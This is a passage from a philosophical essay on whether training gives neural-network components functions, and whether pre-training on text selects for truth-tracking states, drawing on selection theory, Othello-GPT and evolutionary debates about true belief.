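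Suppose half the networks in a population have θ = 0 and half have θ = 1, and those with θ = 1 leave three times as many copies. Their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. If the copying is exact, the average θ rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The covariance between fitness and θ is 0.25 and the second term is zero, so selection accounts for the whole change.

The step that took θ from 0 to 0.6 involves only one network, so fitness can't covary with anything and the equation's first term is zero. The entire change falls into the second term, so by this accounting, gradient descent on a single network involves no selection.

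Frank nevertheless reaches gradient descent from the first term. The covariance equals the variance of θ multiplied by the slope of fitness against θ (0.25 × 1 in the example). As a population narrows around a single value, the slope becomes the gradient. The variance shrinks towards zero, so in plain gradient descent the learning rate sets the step size instead. The formula has the same form, but the variance measured how much the existing members differed, whereas a programmer chooses the learning rate.

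Frank describes the Price equation as notation and says that the law he derives from it is not an empirical hypothesis. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) similarly calls the equation an accounting correspondence. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) make the comparison in the other direction. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, they treat selection as a learning process through which a population gains information about its environment, and they test their bounds on its efficiency experimentally. This mathematics can show precisely how learning resembles selection, but philosophers still have to decide which resemblances matter for functions.

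### Why Garson wants a population

Garson's theory might seem to need the fewest changes to fit a neural network. On his account, differential retention, like differential reproduction, can give a trait a function, but only within a population. People accept selected-effect theories because they distinguish functions from lucky accidents, explain why a trait is there, and allow a trait to malfunction. Garson argues that these theories do so equally well for items that persist without reproducing, so requiring reproduction is arbitrary.

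Garson's main example is the competition between synapses, the junctions through which brain cells communicate. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found that if a kitten cannot see out of one eye from birth, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. But if neither eye can see, the cells keep their connections to both. The researchers inferred that active synapses drive out idle ones, rather than idle ones withering simply from disuse. The surviving synapses are there because they carried visual information, and he concludes that carrying it is their function.

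Garson has to stop his theory from giving functions to rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks hardness is their function. Garson replies that scattered rocks aren't a population, since one rock's survival makes no difference to another's. Neander objected that in a pile, hard rocks would grind down soft ones. Garson responds by borrowing a measure called *linkage*, the number of pairs that affect each other's chances divided by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks where only neighbours affect each other, linkage is 18/45, or 0.4. When several synapses compete for a muscle fibre that will keep only one, linkage is close to 1. Garson leaves open whether a population needs some minimum linkage or whether being a population is a matter of degree.

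Under Hebb's rule, when one brain cell frequently activates another, the connection between them strengthens, whether or not any other connection weakens. Garson holds that this rule alone creates no new functions, because nothing has been selected over anything else. One might think the same of a program that only makes a small adjustment to every weight in a network.

### What could compete during a training run

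The random procedure has a population of sorts, because at each step the old weight and the changed weight compete for one place, much like two synapses on a muscle fibre. Whitelam and colleagues say that their result needs no population, but they mean that it doesn't need many networks at once. Gradient descent also has an old value and a new one, but they don't compete, because the new value replaces the old one even if it turns out to be worse.

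Frank suggests another candidate for the population. He calls stochastic gradient descent a "quasi-population" method because it averages slopes over a sample. But for a language model, the sample consists of passages of text that all go through the same weights, so the passages are more like different days in one animal's life than like different animals.

The weights are a poor candidate because they all stay in the network from start to finish, so none is retained in place of another. They would score highly on linkage, though, since almost every weight affects the output and therefore the slopes of almost all the others.

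Circuits are more promising candidates for selection, because once one circuit predicts a certain kind of token well, little error remains, and the gradient does little to strengthen another circuit that would make the same predictions. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step (weight decay), so a redundant circuit may fade. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a possible example, a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network first memorised particular sums and later switched to a general method that places the numbers around a circle. If the general method took over because it predicted better for the same size of weights, this looks like differential retention among rivals. How many of a large language model's circuits formed in a similar way is an empirical question.

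The clearest population appears in reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model produces answers and a program or a person scores them. Each possible answer to a question has some probability, and because the probabilities add up to 1, one answer can gain only if others lose. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the following pattern for training on checked answers:

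change in an answer's probability = learning rate × current probability × advantage + noise

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. The paper calls the dynamics "replicator-like" because an answer's growth is proportional to its current share, as it is for a type of organism in a population. An answer's advantage depends on its own score and the scores of related answers.

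In pre-training, the tokens in the vocabulary also compete for a fixed total of probability. But the program raises the probability of whatever token the human author wrote, such as "Canberra", even if the model has not produced it and almost never would. Reinforcement learning, like an animal's learning by trial and error, can reward only what the learner did, so it is closer to selection than pre-training is.

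Even then, the population consists of dispositions to give certain answers. An inner state gets a function from this competition only if it helped produce the successful answers and training preserved it for that reason.

### Whether directed change matters

Goldstein and Levinstein note that natural selection works on random mutations, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They think this difference doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both optimisation processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

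Goldstein and Levinstein seem right that mutations don't have to be random. If the mutations in a herd of antelope were more often helpful than harmful, the herd would improve faster, but predators would still catch the slower animals and long legs would still be for running. Their appeal to a goal is weaker, because natural selection has no goal and the heart still has a function. They also don't discuss a more serious difference, which is that there may be no rivals left to select among when change is completely directed.

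Imagine giraffes whose necks grow whenever they stretch, and whose calves inherit the extra length. No giraffe starves or breeds less for having a short neck. Reaching leaves isn't obviously the function of these necks, since they would have grown the same way with nothing to eat up there. They resemble connections that strengthen under Hebb's rule, which depends on how active a connection is, not on whether the activity is useful.

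Now suppose that the giraffes' bodies detect how much more food a slightly longer neck would bring, and lengthen the neck in proportion. There is still no competition between giraffes, but their necks are long because length brings food, and would have stayed short if it brought none. Gradient descent is like this second case because it strengthens a connection to the extent that doing so lowers the loss.

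Garson's reasons for dropping the requirement of reproduction can also be used against his requirement of a population. Those reasons apply to a circuit too, because its effect on the loss can explain why it is there, can distinguish what it is for from its side effects, and sets a standard that it fails to meet if damaged. Garson requires a population so that rocks don't count as having functions, but one could exclude rocks by instead requiring a process that adjusts parts according to what they contribute to a larger system. Some philosophers already allow functions to arise from feedback without selection, though Garson rejects their theories. Shea's account of learning from feedback doesn't require a population either.

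A remaining problem is that gradient descent changes weights according to the predicted effect of the change, so a weight that has just moved away from zero has not yet done anything useful. But training takes many steps, and later gradients depend on what the weight is already doing in the network. This is clearer with weight decay, because a useful connection keeps its strength only if the gradient keeps restoring what decay removes. The case for a function is therefore stronger for a circuit that training has maintained over many steps than for a change made in the last step.

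Gradient descent can probably give functions to parts of a network, if having a function only requires that a part's effects explain why it persists. Someone who applies Garson's theory strictly should accept such functions only where there was competition, as there is between answers in reinforcement learning and perhaps between some circuits in pre-training.

### Genes, circuits and by-products

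*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) draws on a debate in biology to address which parts of a network have functions. George Williams and Richard Dawkins popularised the gene's-eye view, on which genes are the only units of selection. Critics replied that genes succeed or fail as parts of organised bodies. The philosopher David Hull accordingly distinguished *replicators*, such as genes, which get copied, from *interactors*, such as zebras, which interact with their environment in ways that make some replicators more successful than others.

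Grzankowski and colleagues think that people who call a language model "just" a next-token predictor make a mistake similar to that of the gene's-eye theorists. Predicting tokens is how the model assembles its sentences, but that doesn't explain what it has learned about how they fit together. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why only the first is good at answering questions about pitchers.

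One argument for the analogy between gradient descent and natural selection uses a simple model of reinforcement. A learner picks responses at random, and each success adds to the "learning weight" of the response that earned it. If these weights are treated as shares of a population, the learner's habits change as a population does under natural selection. But learning weights belong to whole responses and are not the weights of a neural network, so the comparison fits reinforcement learning better than pre-training. The analogy is also limited inside the network, where nothing obviously corresponds to selfish genes, which spread by copying themselves around the genome even when this harms the organism. A circuit cannot copy itself, and pre-training adjusts all the weights using gradients of the same loss.

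Functions can exist at several levels at once. A heart valve stops blood from flowing backwards, which helps the heart pump, which helps keep the animal alive. In a language model, a circuit might connect "it" with an earlier noun and so help the whole model predict the next word. A single weight will often be too small a unit to have its own function, because its effect depends on thousands of others and it may contribute to several circuits.

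Much of a trained network may have no function. Some weights barely affect the loss and may stay near their random starting values. Useful circuits also have side effects, just as the heart makes noise when it pumps blood. For example, a circuit might distinguish encyclopaedias from joke forums by their vocabulary. Its activity would correlate with truth, because encyclopaedias are more accurate, even if that correlation had never helped the network to predict anything.

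A trait also doesn't need to be useful to become more common during training. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that a pattern of thinking will increase through reinforcement learning if it correlates with high reward. That correlation isn't enough to give the pattern a function, because a pattern can spread just by accompanying the behaviour that earns the reward. The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* imagines two ways of completing a coding task, one happy and one distressed, that earn the same reward. In its simple model, whichever way is more common at the start can become more dominant as learning goes on. If the happy way started out more common, someone who looked only at the finished system might wrongly suppose that it had earned more reward.

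The best way to tell a circuit's function from a by-product would be to interfere with training. If researchers prevented the circuit from having a certain effect, and it still formed and persisted as before, that effect would not be its function. Interfering with a finished model shows only what the circuit does now.

### Frozen weights and rival models

Natural selection continues to act on hearts, but once a model's weights are frozen, a useless circuit lasts as long as a useful one because both are stored in the same file. Some selected-effect theorists count only recent selection, so on their view a vestigial organ can lose its old function. This is not a problem for a network while its weights stay frozen, because the last stretch of training still explains why its circuits are as they are, however long ago it ended.

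Selection can also take place between models. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. They may test several, release the best, and discard the others. They also compare separate training runs, and companies copy successful models and retire older ones. Even a strict selected-effect theorist should accept this as selection, because real variants compete for a limited number of places and the winners are copied. The developers' intentions may also give the chosen model design functions.

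Grzankowski and colleagues argue that people using a product for something isn't enough to give it that function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it a better toy, so now it is a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers developed it to displace water and don't seem to have changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so on this view it is still a water displacer. Grzankowski and colleagues liken language models to Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. People don't give a base model the function of supplying facts by asking it for them, but developers might if they alter or choose models according to how well the models supply facts.

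Choosing between whole models is a crude form of selection, however. Picking the best of 1,024 checkpoints supplies at most 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024), less than it takes to specify a single 16-bit weight. The choice cannot explain complex structure that all the candidates share, such as a circuit for recalling capital cities. But if developers keep one model because it makes fewer factual errors than the others, then whatever made it more accurate survives for that reason.

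## Whether predicting text selects for truth

Even if training can give functions to parts of a network, sceptics argue that nothing in a model that has only been pre-trained can have the function of tracking truth.

### The sceptical argument

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model strings together forms of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without any model of the world. A year later Murray Shanahan argued that a "bare-bones" language model only predicts sequences of words. Some of these sequences happen to be statements, but only the people asking the questions can see their special relation to truth. Shanahan allows that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopaedia does, but someone who said Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda would be speaking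 figuratively.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) follows Shea in holding that a system succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that stabilised its behaviour in the past. In pre-training, the match between a model's predictions and the actual next tokens stabilises its behaviour. If the likeliest continuation of a passage is false, training does not select against producing it. Williams concludes that a purely pre-trained model has the task of producing probable text, and that it succeeds at this task even when that text is false.

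Put together, these points suggest the following argument.

1. A state has a truth-directed function only if training kept earlier states of its kind because they were true.
2. Pre-training keeps a state only because it improves the prediction of the next token.
3. How good a prediction is depends on what the author wrote, whether or not it was true.
4. So pre-training never keeps a state because it is true.
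5. So nothing in a purely pre-trained model has a truth-directed function.

The first premise comes from selected-effect theories, and anyone who prefers causal-role functions can reject it. The second is roughly right if we set by-products aside, and the third describes the next-token loss. The doubtful step is from the third to the fourth. Williams does not make this inference, because a model whose overall task is prediction could still have parts that track the world.

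### What it costs to contradict a myth

Suppose that a sentence beginning "Seen from the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" appears many times in the training text, and always ends with "visible" or "invisible". The wall is in fact invisible from the Moon, but 70 per cent of the authors write "visible". If the model gives "visible" a probability of q, its average loss on the last word is

expected loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

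The expected loss is lowest when q is 0.7, at about 0.61 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). A model that gave "visible" a probability of only 0.05, because the myth is false, would have an expected loss of about 2.11 nats. Gradient descent would therefore raise that probability until it reached 0.7.

Even when most authors are right, a model's loss is higher if it gives the true word more probability than the share of authors who wrote it. If 70 per cent of them wrote "invisible", a model that gave that word a probability of 0.95 would have an average loss of about 0.93 nats, compared with 0.61 for a model that gave it 0.7.

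The example so far treats every occurrence of the sentence alike, but a real model can also use the rest of the passage. Suppose that a quarter of the texts come from careful authors, 10 per cent of whom repeat the myth, and the rest come from careless authors, 90 per cent of whom do. The overall rate is still 70 per cent. A model that can distinguish the two groups will assign "visible" a probability of 0.1 in careful texts and 0.9 in careless ones, and its expected loss will fall to about 0.33 nats.

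A predictor could do this by representing which answer is correct and favouring it only in the careful texts. It could also do it by storing what each group usually writes. Both methods give the same probabilities, so the loss determines the best predictor's outputs in each context but not how it produces them.

### Truth as a means to prediction

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply to Bender and Shanahan. They imagine an investor who cares only about the return on her investments. She needs beliefs about how companies will perform to make a profit, so the fact that she is "merely" maximising profit does not show that she has no beliefs. In decision theory generally, an agent cares only about utilities but combines them with probabilities to choose acts. A language model might likewise track truth as a means of predicting tokens. Goldstein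 and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose words would be easier to predict for a model with some grasp of physics.

The investor example shows that someone can have beliefs while pursuing a goal other than truth. But she already had beliefs before she began investing, so the example does not show that pursuing profit would produce beliefs in something that started with none. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They also note that a sceptic could grant that models track something useful but deny that what they track can be true or false.

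A longer passage shows more clearly how truth could help with prediction. Suppose someone writes on a travel forum that she is flying to Sydney to visit the Australian parliament. The replies will probably tell her that it is in Canberra. A model that represented Sydney as the capital might predict her message well, but it would predict the replies poorly. Williams imagines a similar case in which the context suggests that the author knows little geography. The model might start with the actual capital and then shift away from it, because this author is likely to get it wrong.

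In a model like this, a state could improve predictions because it was true, even when the author's statement was false. The fourth step of the sceptical argument would be mistaken, although the second and third premises would still hold. The truth of the state would help explain the good score, even though the score depended only on the text.

Being useful for prediction still isn't enough to give a state a function. A state that tracked capital cities might reduce the loss, but training may never produce one. Or the network may have a state that correlates with truth only as a by-product, as with the circuit that distinguishes encyclopaedias from joke forums.

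Sometimes the best predictor doesn't need beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models, by Peter Godfrey-Smith, Elliott Sober and others, of when an animal benefits from learning about its surroundings and when it does better with a fixed response. A fixed response is enough to predict a good deal of text. For example, a system can predict that "time" follows "Once upon a" without knowing anything about the world.

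### What compression favours

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish two kinds of function. A model's *proximate function* is to predict the next token, and the text alone determines whether it succeeds. Its *ultimate functions* are the broader things it does by predicting tokens, such as describing real states of affairs accurately, and success at these can depend on the world. They claim that training can give some inner states the function of carrying information about the world, but not that models have minds or understand language.

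This distinction fits post-training better than pre-training. When raters judge answers for accuracy, producing tokens is a means of giving accurate answers. Pre-training scores only predictions, so tracking the world could at most be a means of predicting, as pumping blood is a means of staying alive. A state could still have the function of tracking the world, but it would be odd to call that function more "ultimate" than prediction.

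Coelho Mollo and Millière think pre-training creates strong pressure towards states that track whatever the text describes, because there are many more ways to describe the world than there are facts to describe. Suppose there are 200 countries and writers have 50 ways of stating a country's capital. A network could memorise all 10,000 sentences, or it could store 200 capitals and 50 sentence patterns, only 250 items in total. The second method takes much less capacity and also works for combinations that never appeared in training.

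They support this with a mathematical link between prediction and compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ q bits for a token the model gave probability q, so a lower loss means a shorter encoding of the text. In the Great Wall example, encoding the last word takes about 0.88 bits on average if the model's probabilities match how often the writers use each word, and about 3.05 bits if the model gives the myth a probability of only 0.05.

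Compressing text favours a short summary of it, but that summary need not be a list of facts. A table of the answers people usually give for the capitals of 200 countries is as short as a table of the actual capitals, and it gives better predictions wherever the usual answer is wrong. Suppose 10 countries have a popular wrong answer, and the network has to predict both careful and careless authors. It could store either the 200 true answers and 10 popular mistakes or the 200 popular answers and 10 corrections, and both would take up the same space.

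Training may favor truth if true answers also help to predict other things, such as where embassies are and which city the prime minister flies home to. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks form truth-tracking states for such reasons.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Neel Nanda and colleagues then altered the activations so that one player's disc would count as the other's. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, so it was evidently using this information to predict moves.

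The Othello model's representation of the board is a good candidate for something that training kept because it was accurate. But the Othello case can't show whether training selected for fit with the text or fit with the facts, because the recorded moves determine the position exactly, so any representation that fits the record also fits the board. In contrast, a sentence about the capital of Australia can be wrong, and nothing in the sentence settles which city is the capital. Goldstein and Levinstein also compare the rules of Othello to a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others, and they doubt that modelling such rules is enough for a model of the physical world.

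In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say they hold the argument from pre-training "more tentatively" than their argument from fine-tuning. They find the pre-training argument most plausible for formally constrained domains such as board games. They also say that a model's states might have contents that don't match human concepts at all, because its training differs so much from anything in human history.

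### Four things a state might be about

Suppose pre-training did keep a state because it matched something, and the state becomes active for the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The state might represent that these words tend to occur together, that people say Canberra is the capital, that people believe it is, or that it is. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) identifies this as the main difficulty for teleosemantics. Supporters of teleosemantics have to show that models have functions directed at particular things in the world, and that representing those things helps to fulfil the functions.

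All four contents usually coincide, but they differ in some cases. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", although most authors who name the capital get it right. Williams mentions this pair, along with Nigeria and Lagos, as a likely case where word statistics differ from geography. People often say they have read the terms and conditions, but hardly anyone believes them. Most people might both say and believe, falsely, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Williams also imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has not spread and nobody has retrained the model.

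The table shows whether a state that was active for each statement would be accurate, given each of the four contents.

| Statement | Words occur together | People say so | People believe so | It is so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | Yes | No | No | No |
| I have read the terms and conditions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
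| Warsaw is the capital of Poland (after the move) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two cases differ in their training history. Warsaw was the capital throughout training, so the model's successes with "Warsaw" fit all four contents equally well. In the Great Wall case, the text was already false during training, and the model reduced its loss by following it. This counts more strongly against a truth-directed function than a high failure rate would, because failures normally bring no benefit, but a false prediction that matches the text reduces loss as much as a true one.

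The theories of content treat this history differently. On Neander's theory, a state represents what selection favoured the system for responding to, and a text-only network has only ever responded to tokens. Saying that it responds to cities by way of words, as a frog responds to objects by way of light, assumes that training favoured the response to words because of its connection with cities, which is the point in dispute. Dretske's strict notion of indication doesn't help either, since it requires the state to have occurred during learning only when the statement was true.

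For Millikan, a state's content depends on its consumer, here the later layers that turn the state into probabilities. If those layers use the state only to raise the probability of "Canberra", they succeed when the author writes "Canberra", so the content is about text. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a similar conclusion about one algorithm for producing word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a network. On Mallory's analysis, embeddings both direct and describe, and they describe the contexts in which words appear. Papineau's theory also suggests that the content is about text if a network's specific function is to predict text.

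The result could differ if later layers combined the state with information about the author, as in the forum example. They would then predict both the mistake and the correction well only if the state matched the facts, or at least matched what well-informed people say. A consumer-based theory therefore can't assign the state a content until we know how the network uses it.

Buckner's forward-looking theory gives less support to the claim that predicting text selects for truth. Further pre-training would bring the network's predictions closer to the text, so it would switch from Warsaw to Kraków only once enough people had written about the move. It would not correct the myth about the Great Wall unless people had corrected it in writing first.

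*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes the sceptical side, concluding that the activations and features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. This conclusion is more plausible if the statistics include how likely a word is given everything before it, which is close to what people say in that context. It would be too narrow if "co-occurrence" meant only which words tend to appear near each other, because a model that relied on such pairings would name Sydney as Australia's capital. The paper also argues that a system can be competent about the world without representing it, at least where understanding is concerned. So a model's good answers wouldn't by themselves refute the paper's conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective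 Control*, reports Quentin Ruyant's related view that models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production and not the world.

Williams thinks an experiment could help decide the question. On Shea's theory, the answer depends on which correspondence the network exploits. Researchers could adjust a layer's activations to match more closely either the real relations between countries and capitals or the statistics of the words. If the first adjustment improved the network's performance more, this would suggest that it relies on the real relations. For a purely pre-trained model, improvement has to mean giving higher probabilities to the words people actually write, since that is its task.

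Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. When they changed two pre-trained models' activations for a city to match its true coordinates less closely, the models became worse at naming the country it was in. But as Williams points out, the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true, and did not compare this effect with the effect of disturbing a match to word statistics. The experiment therefore suggests that the models use geographical information, but it does not show why training kept that information.

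Another approach ignores the training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a component's function comes from what it contributes to the purpose for which people design, deploy or use the whole system. Roman builders knew nothing about the minerals that made their concrete last in seawater, but the minerals still served the builders' purpose. Likewise, a component could have the function of carrying information about capital cities because it helps a chatbot answer factual questions, whatever the chatbot's original training task was.

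This proposal allows for error, and it fits how researchers try to explain failures in the systems people use. But the content it assigns to a state can change even when the network doesn't. If one company used a model to answer questions and another used an identical copy to write fiction, the same activation might misrepresent the world in the first model but not in the second. A selected-effect theorist will say that the proposal describes what the owners want from the model without settling what the model's states are for.

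### Whether evolution selects for true belief

Evolution, like training on text prediction, does not directly reward true beliefs. W. V. Quine thought that it nevertheless favoured animals that reason well. He argued that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce.

Stephen Stich objected that some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose an animal gains 1 unit from eating a safe mushroom and loses 100 units from eating a poisonous one. It should avoid any mushroom with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being poisonous. An animal that concluded "poisonous" whenever the chance reached 2 per cent would be wrong about most of the mushrooms it rejected, but it would do better than one that waited for strong evidence. Philosophers call this the "better safe than sorry" argument.

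The caution could lie in the animal's actions rather than its beliefs. The animal could correctly judge that a mushroom was probably safe and still leave it alone. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett made this distinction in a 2009 review of whether evolution ever favours false beliefs. They thought the best candidates for such beliefs were "positive illusions", such as unrealistic confidence in one's own abilities or prospects. Christopher Stephens had earlier used a model of beliefs and desires to argue that selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in many circumstances, though not all.

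One reason to expect selection to favor true beliefs is that a single belief can guide many actions. The false belief that every mushroom is poisonous may keep someone from eating a dangerous one, but it won't help her find a poisonous one for her arrows.

Stich's cautious animal might still have beliefs with a truth-directed function. Its belief that a mushroom is poisonous, like the beaver's splash, could be false nearly every time and survive because of the few times it was true. Positive illusions are harder to explain this way. If a patient's unrealistic optimism helps her recover, it helps despite being false, just as predicting a popular myth reduces a language model's loss even though the myth is false.

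Donald Hoffman and colleagues defend a more radical claim, called "fitness beats truth". Suppose an animal chooses between two territories, each equally likely to have 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of water. Too little or too much water is bad, so the four amounts are worth 1, 5, 5 and 1 to the animal. It can perceive only two categories. If it distinguishes low amounts (1 and 2) from high ones (3 and 4), each category is worth 3 on average, so its perception doesn't help it choose. If it distinguishes 2 and 3 from 1 and 4, it can pick a good territory whenever there is one, which is three times in four, and its average payoff rises to 4. Hoffman and colleagues proved that, for randomly chosen payoffs, strategies tuned to fitness almost always beat strategies tuned to the true state of the world when there are many perceptual categories.

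A teleosemanticist can accept this result and still say that the second animal perceives something true. Its state occurs when the amount of water is suitable, which is why the state was useful. The theorem shows that selection need not favour categories that preserve the order of amounts in the world. This is a weaker conclusion than saying that selection favours false representations.

Critics have also questioned how general the result is. Manolo Martínez argued that it holds only for animals that respond to simple cues. When an animal must combine several kinds of information to work out what is useful, it does best by first building a picture of the objective facts. Marlene Berke and colleagues found in evolutionary simulations that selection can favor accurate perception when goals vary but the perceptual system stays the same. In the water example, an animal that sometimes needs to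 wade across would gain little from a category that groups the shallowest water with the deepest.

Text prediction also involves many different tasks. A state that helped to predict atlases, news reports, travel advice and arguments would be more useful if it matched the facts that connect them, whereas a state used only to complete one stock sentence about the Great Wall could follow the usual wording. This makes truth-tracking more likely in a large model than the myth example suggests, though how much more likely depends on how widely the model uses the same state.

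### Whether the sceptical argument proves too much

The sceptical argument seems to apply to animals as well. Natural selection keeps a trait only because it helps animals leave descendants, and how many descendants an animal leaves depends on what it does, whether or not its beliefs are true. By the same reasoning, natural selection never keeps a state because it is true. If this argument fails for animals, it also fails for language models unless the two differ in some relevant way.

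Goldstein and Levinstein say that the sceptic's argument overgeneralises because people also rely on pattern recognition and statistical learning. This reply is weaker than the comparison with natural selection, which directly addresses the sceptic's complaint about what training rewards. People learn by pattern recognition for many purposes, so the fact that they rely on it doesn't answer that complaint.

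Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept the consequence for animals. They hold that selection can explain only a relation between inner states and the world that falls short of mental content. If a sceptic about language models sides with them, the sceptic's objection applies to animals too. Mann and Pain (2021) defend teleosemantics against Hutto and Myin in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*.

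A more promising approach is to look for a difference between animals and language models. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that lacked language and evolved to feed and flee, and that it loses its force for systems selected for linguistic adequacy. A frog that catches a pellet gets no food from it, even if every other frog makes the same mistake, whereas a model that repeats a common mistake has a low loss because so many authors make it.

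The world influences pre-training only through authors. If Canberra were not Australia's capital, people would have written something else, and the model would have learned that instead. Reynolds calls this inherited constraint, because the authors' observations and corrections can affect a model that no longer has access to either. When the facts change after training, a text-only model with fixed weights cannot detect the change.

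An indirect connection isn't a problem in itself. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard about it from others. Once we know what an author wrote, the facts make no further difference to the loss, but this doesn't show that they are irrelevant to what training selects for. Similarly, once we know how many calories a frog absorbed, it makes no further difference to its survival that they came from a fly, yet its signal can still be about food.

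The general argument therefore proves too much. The loss depends only on text, but this doesn't rule out truth-directed functions, just as evolution's dependence on survival and reproduction alone doesn't rule them out. A narrower argument avoids this problem. Where the training text differed from the facts, a state that fed directly into the next word helped by matching the text, so its function was at most to match what people write. To have a truth-directed function, a state would have to help prediction in some other way, such as by helping to predict who would make a mistake and who would correct it.

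Even then, training would have difficulty distinguishing the truth from the best available opinion. For about thirty years before 1956, biologists generally wrote that human cells had 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46. Representing the correct number would have done little or nothing to improve the predictions of a model trained only on their writings, because nobody had pointed out the error. The biologists were wrong too, but they could look through a microscope and count again, so the connection between their beliefs and chromosomes did not depend only on what other people had written.

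## How a text predictor can come to track truth

Researchers often study how prediction shapes a network's inner states by training small networks on artificial data, because nobody can list every fact behind a real model's training text. With artificial data, they know exactly what produced each sequence and can check whether the network's activations contain information about it.

### Recovering a board from a list of moves

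In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move represented as a single token, such as "F5".

After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. The network had not simply memorised games. When the researchers trained it without the games that began with one particular opening move, which make up a quarter of all possible games, its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent.

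A probe read the board almost perfectly from the trained network, but the same kind of probe misread 26 per cent of squares in an untrained one. This comparison matters because a powerful probe might work out the position itself from any record of the moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to finding that a creature which keeps calling out legal moves has also laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your game. To test whether the creature uses the grid, you could move a seed and see whether the moves it calls out change.

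Li and colleagues similarly changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the network continue. Judged by the legal moves on the new board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it. In positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have copied the right answers for those positions from any game in its training data.

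Simple linear probes at first did badly, with error rates above 20 per cent. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network encodes discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. In these terms, the rule for legal moves is the same for both players, so the code suits the layers that use it. This is the sort of code one would expect on a theory like Millikan's, where content depends on the consumer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer network. Similar results hold for other designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board from them with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

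Later findings complicate the account of how the network gets from the board to a move. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Lin and colleagues suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. They also cite Vafa and colleagues, who found that models can pass the usual tests even when their internal representation of a game or a city map is partly incoherent. If each narrow rule relied on its own partial cues, the network might have no single representation of the board that training preserved because it was accurate. The interventions count against this, since changing one square usually changed the predictions as the rules of Othello require, and many narrow rules could all use the same representation of the board.

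Othello-GPT therefore probably contains states whose function is to track the board position. But every game in its data was legal, so training never rewarded the network for reproducing mistakes.

### Estimating what the text leaves open

Unlike a list of Othello moves, which determines the board position, a piece of writing usually leaves some doubt about what produced it. A *hidden Markov model* is a simple mathematical version of this situation. It moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step, and an observer sees only the tokens.

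Suppose a machine is always in state A or state B. In state A it prints "a" 80 per cent of the time and "b" the rest of the time, and in state B the percentages are reversed. After each letter, it has a 10 per cent chance of switching states. An observer who starts out undecided should, on seeing an "a", raise the probability of state A to 80 per cent. Allowing for a possible switch lowers this to 74 per cent, so the chance that the next letter is "a" is

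0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 ≈ 0.64

If another "a" appears, the probability of state A rises to about 84 per cent, after allowing for another switch. Someone who didn't keep a running estimate like this would predict the letters less well.

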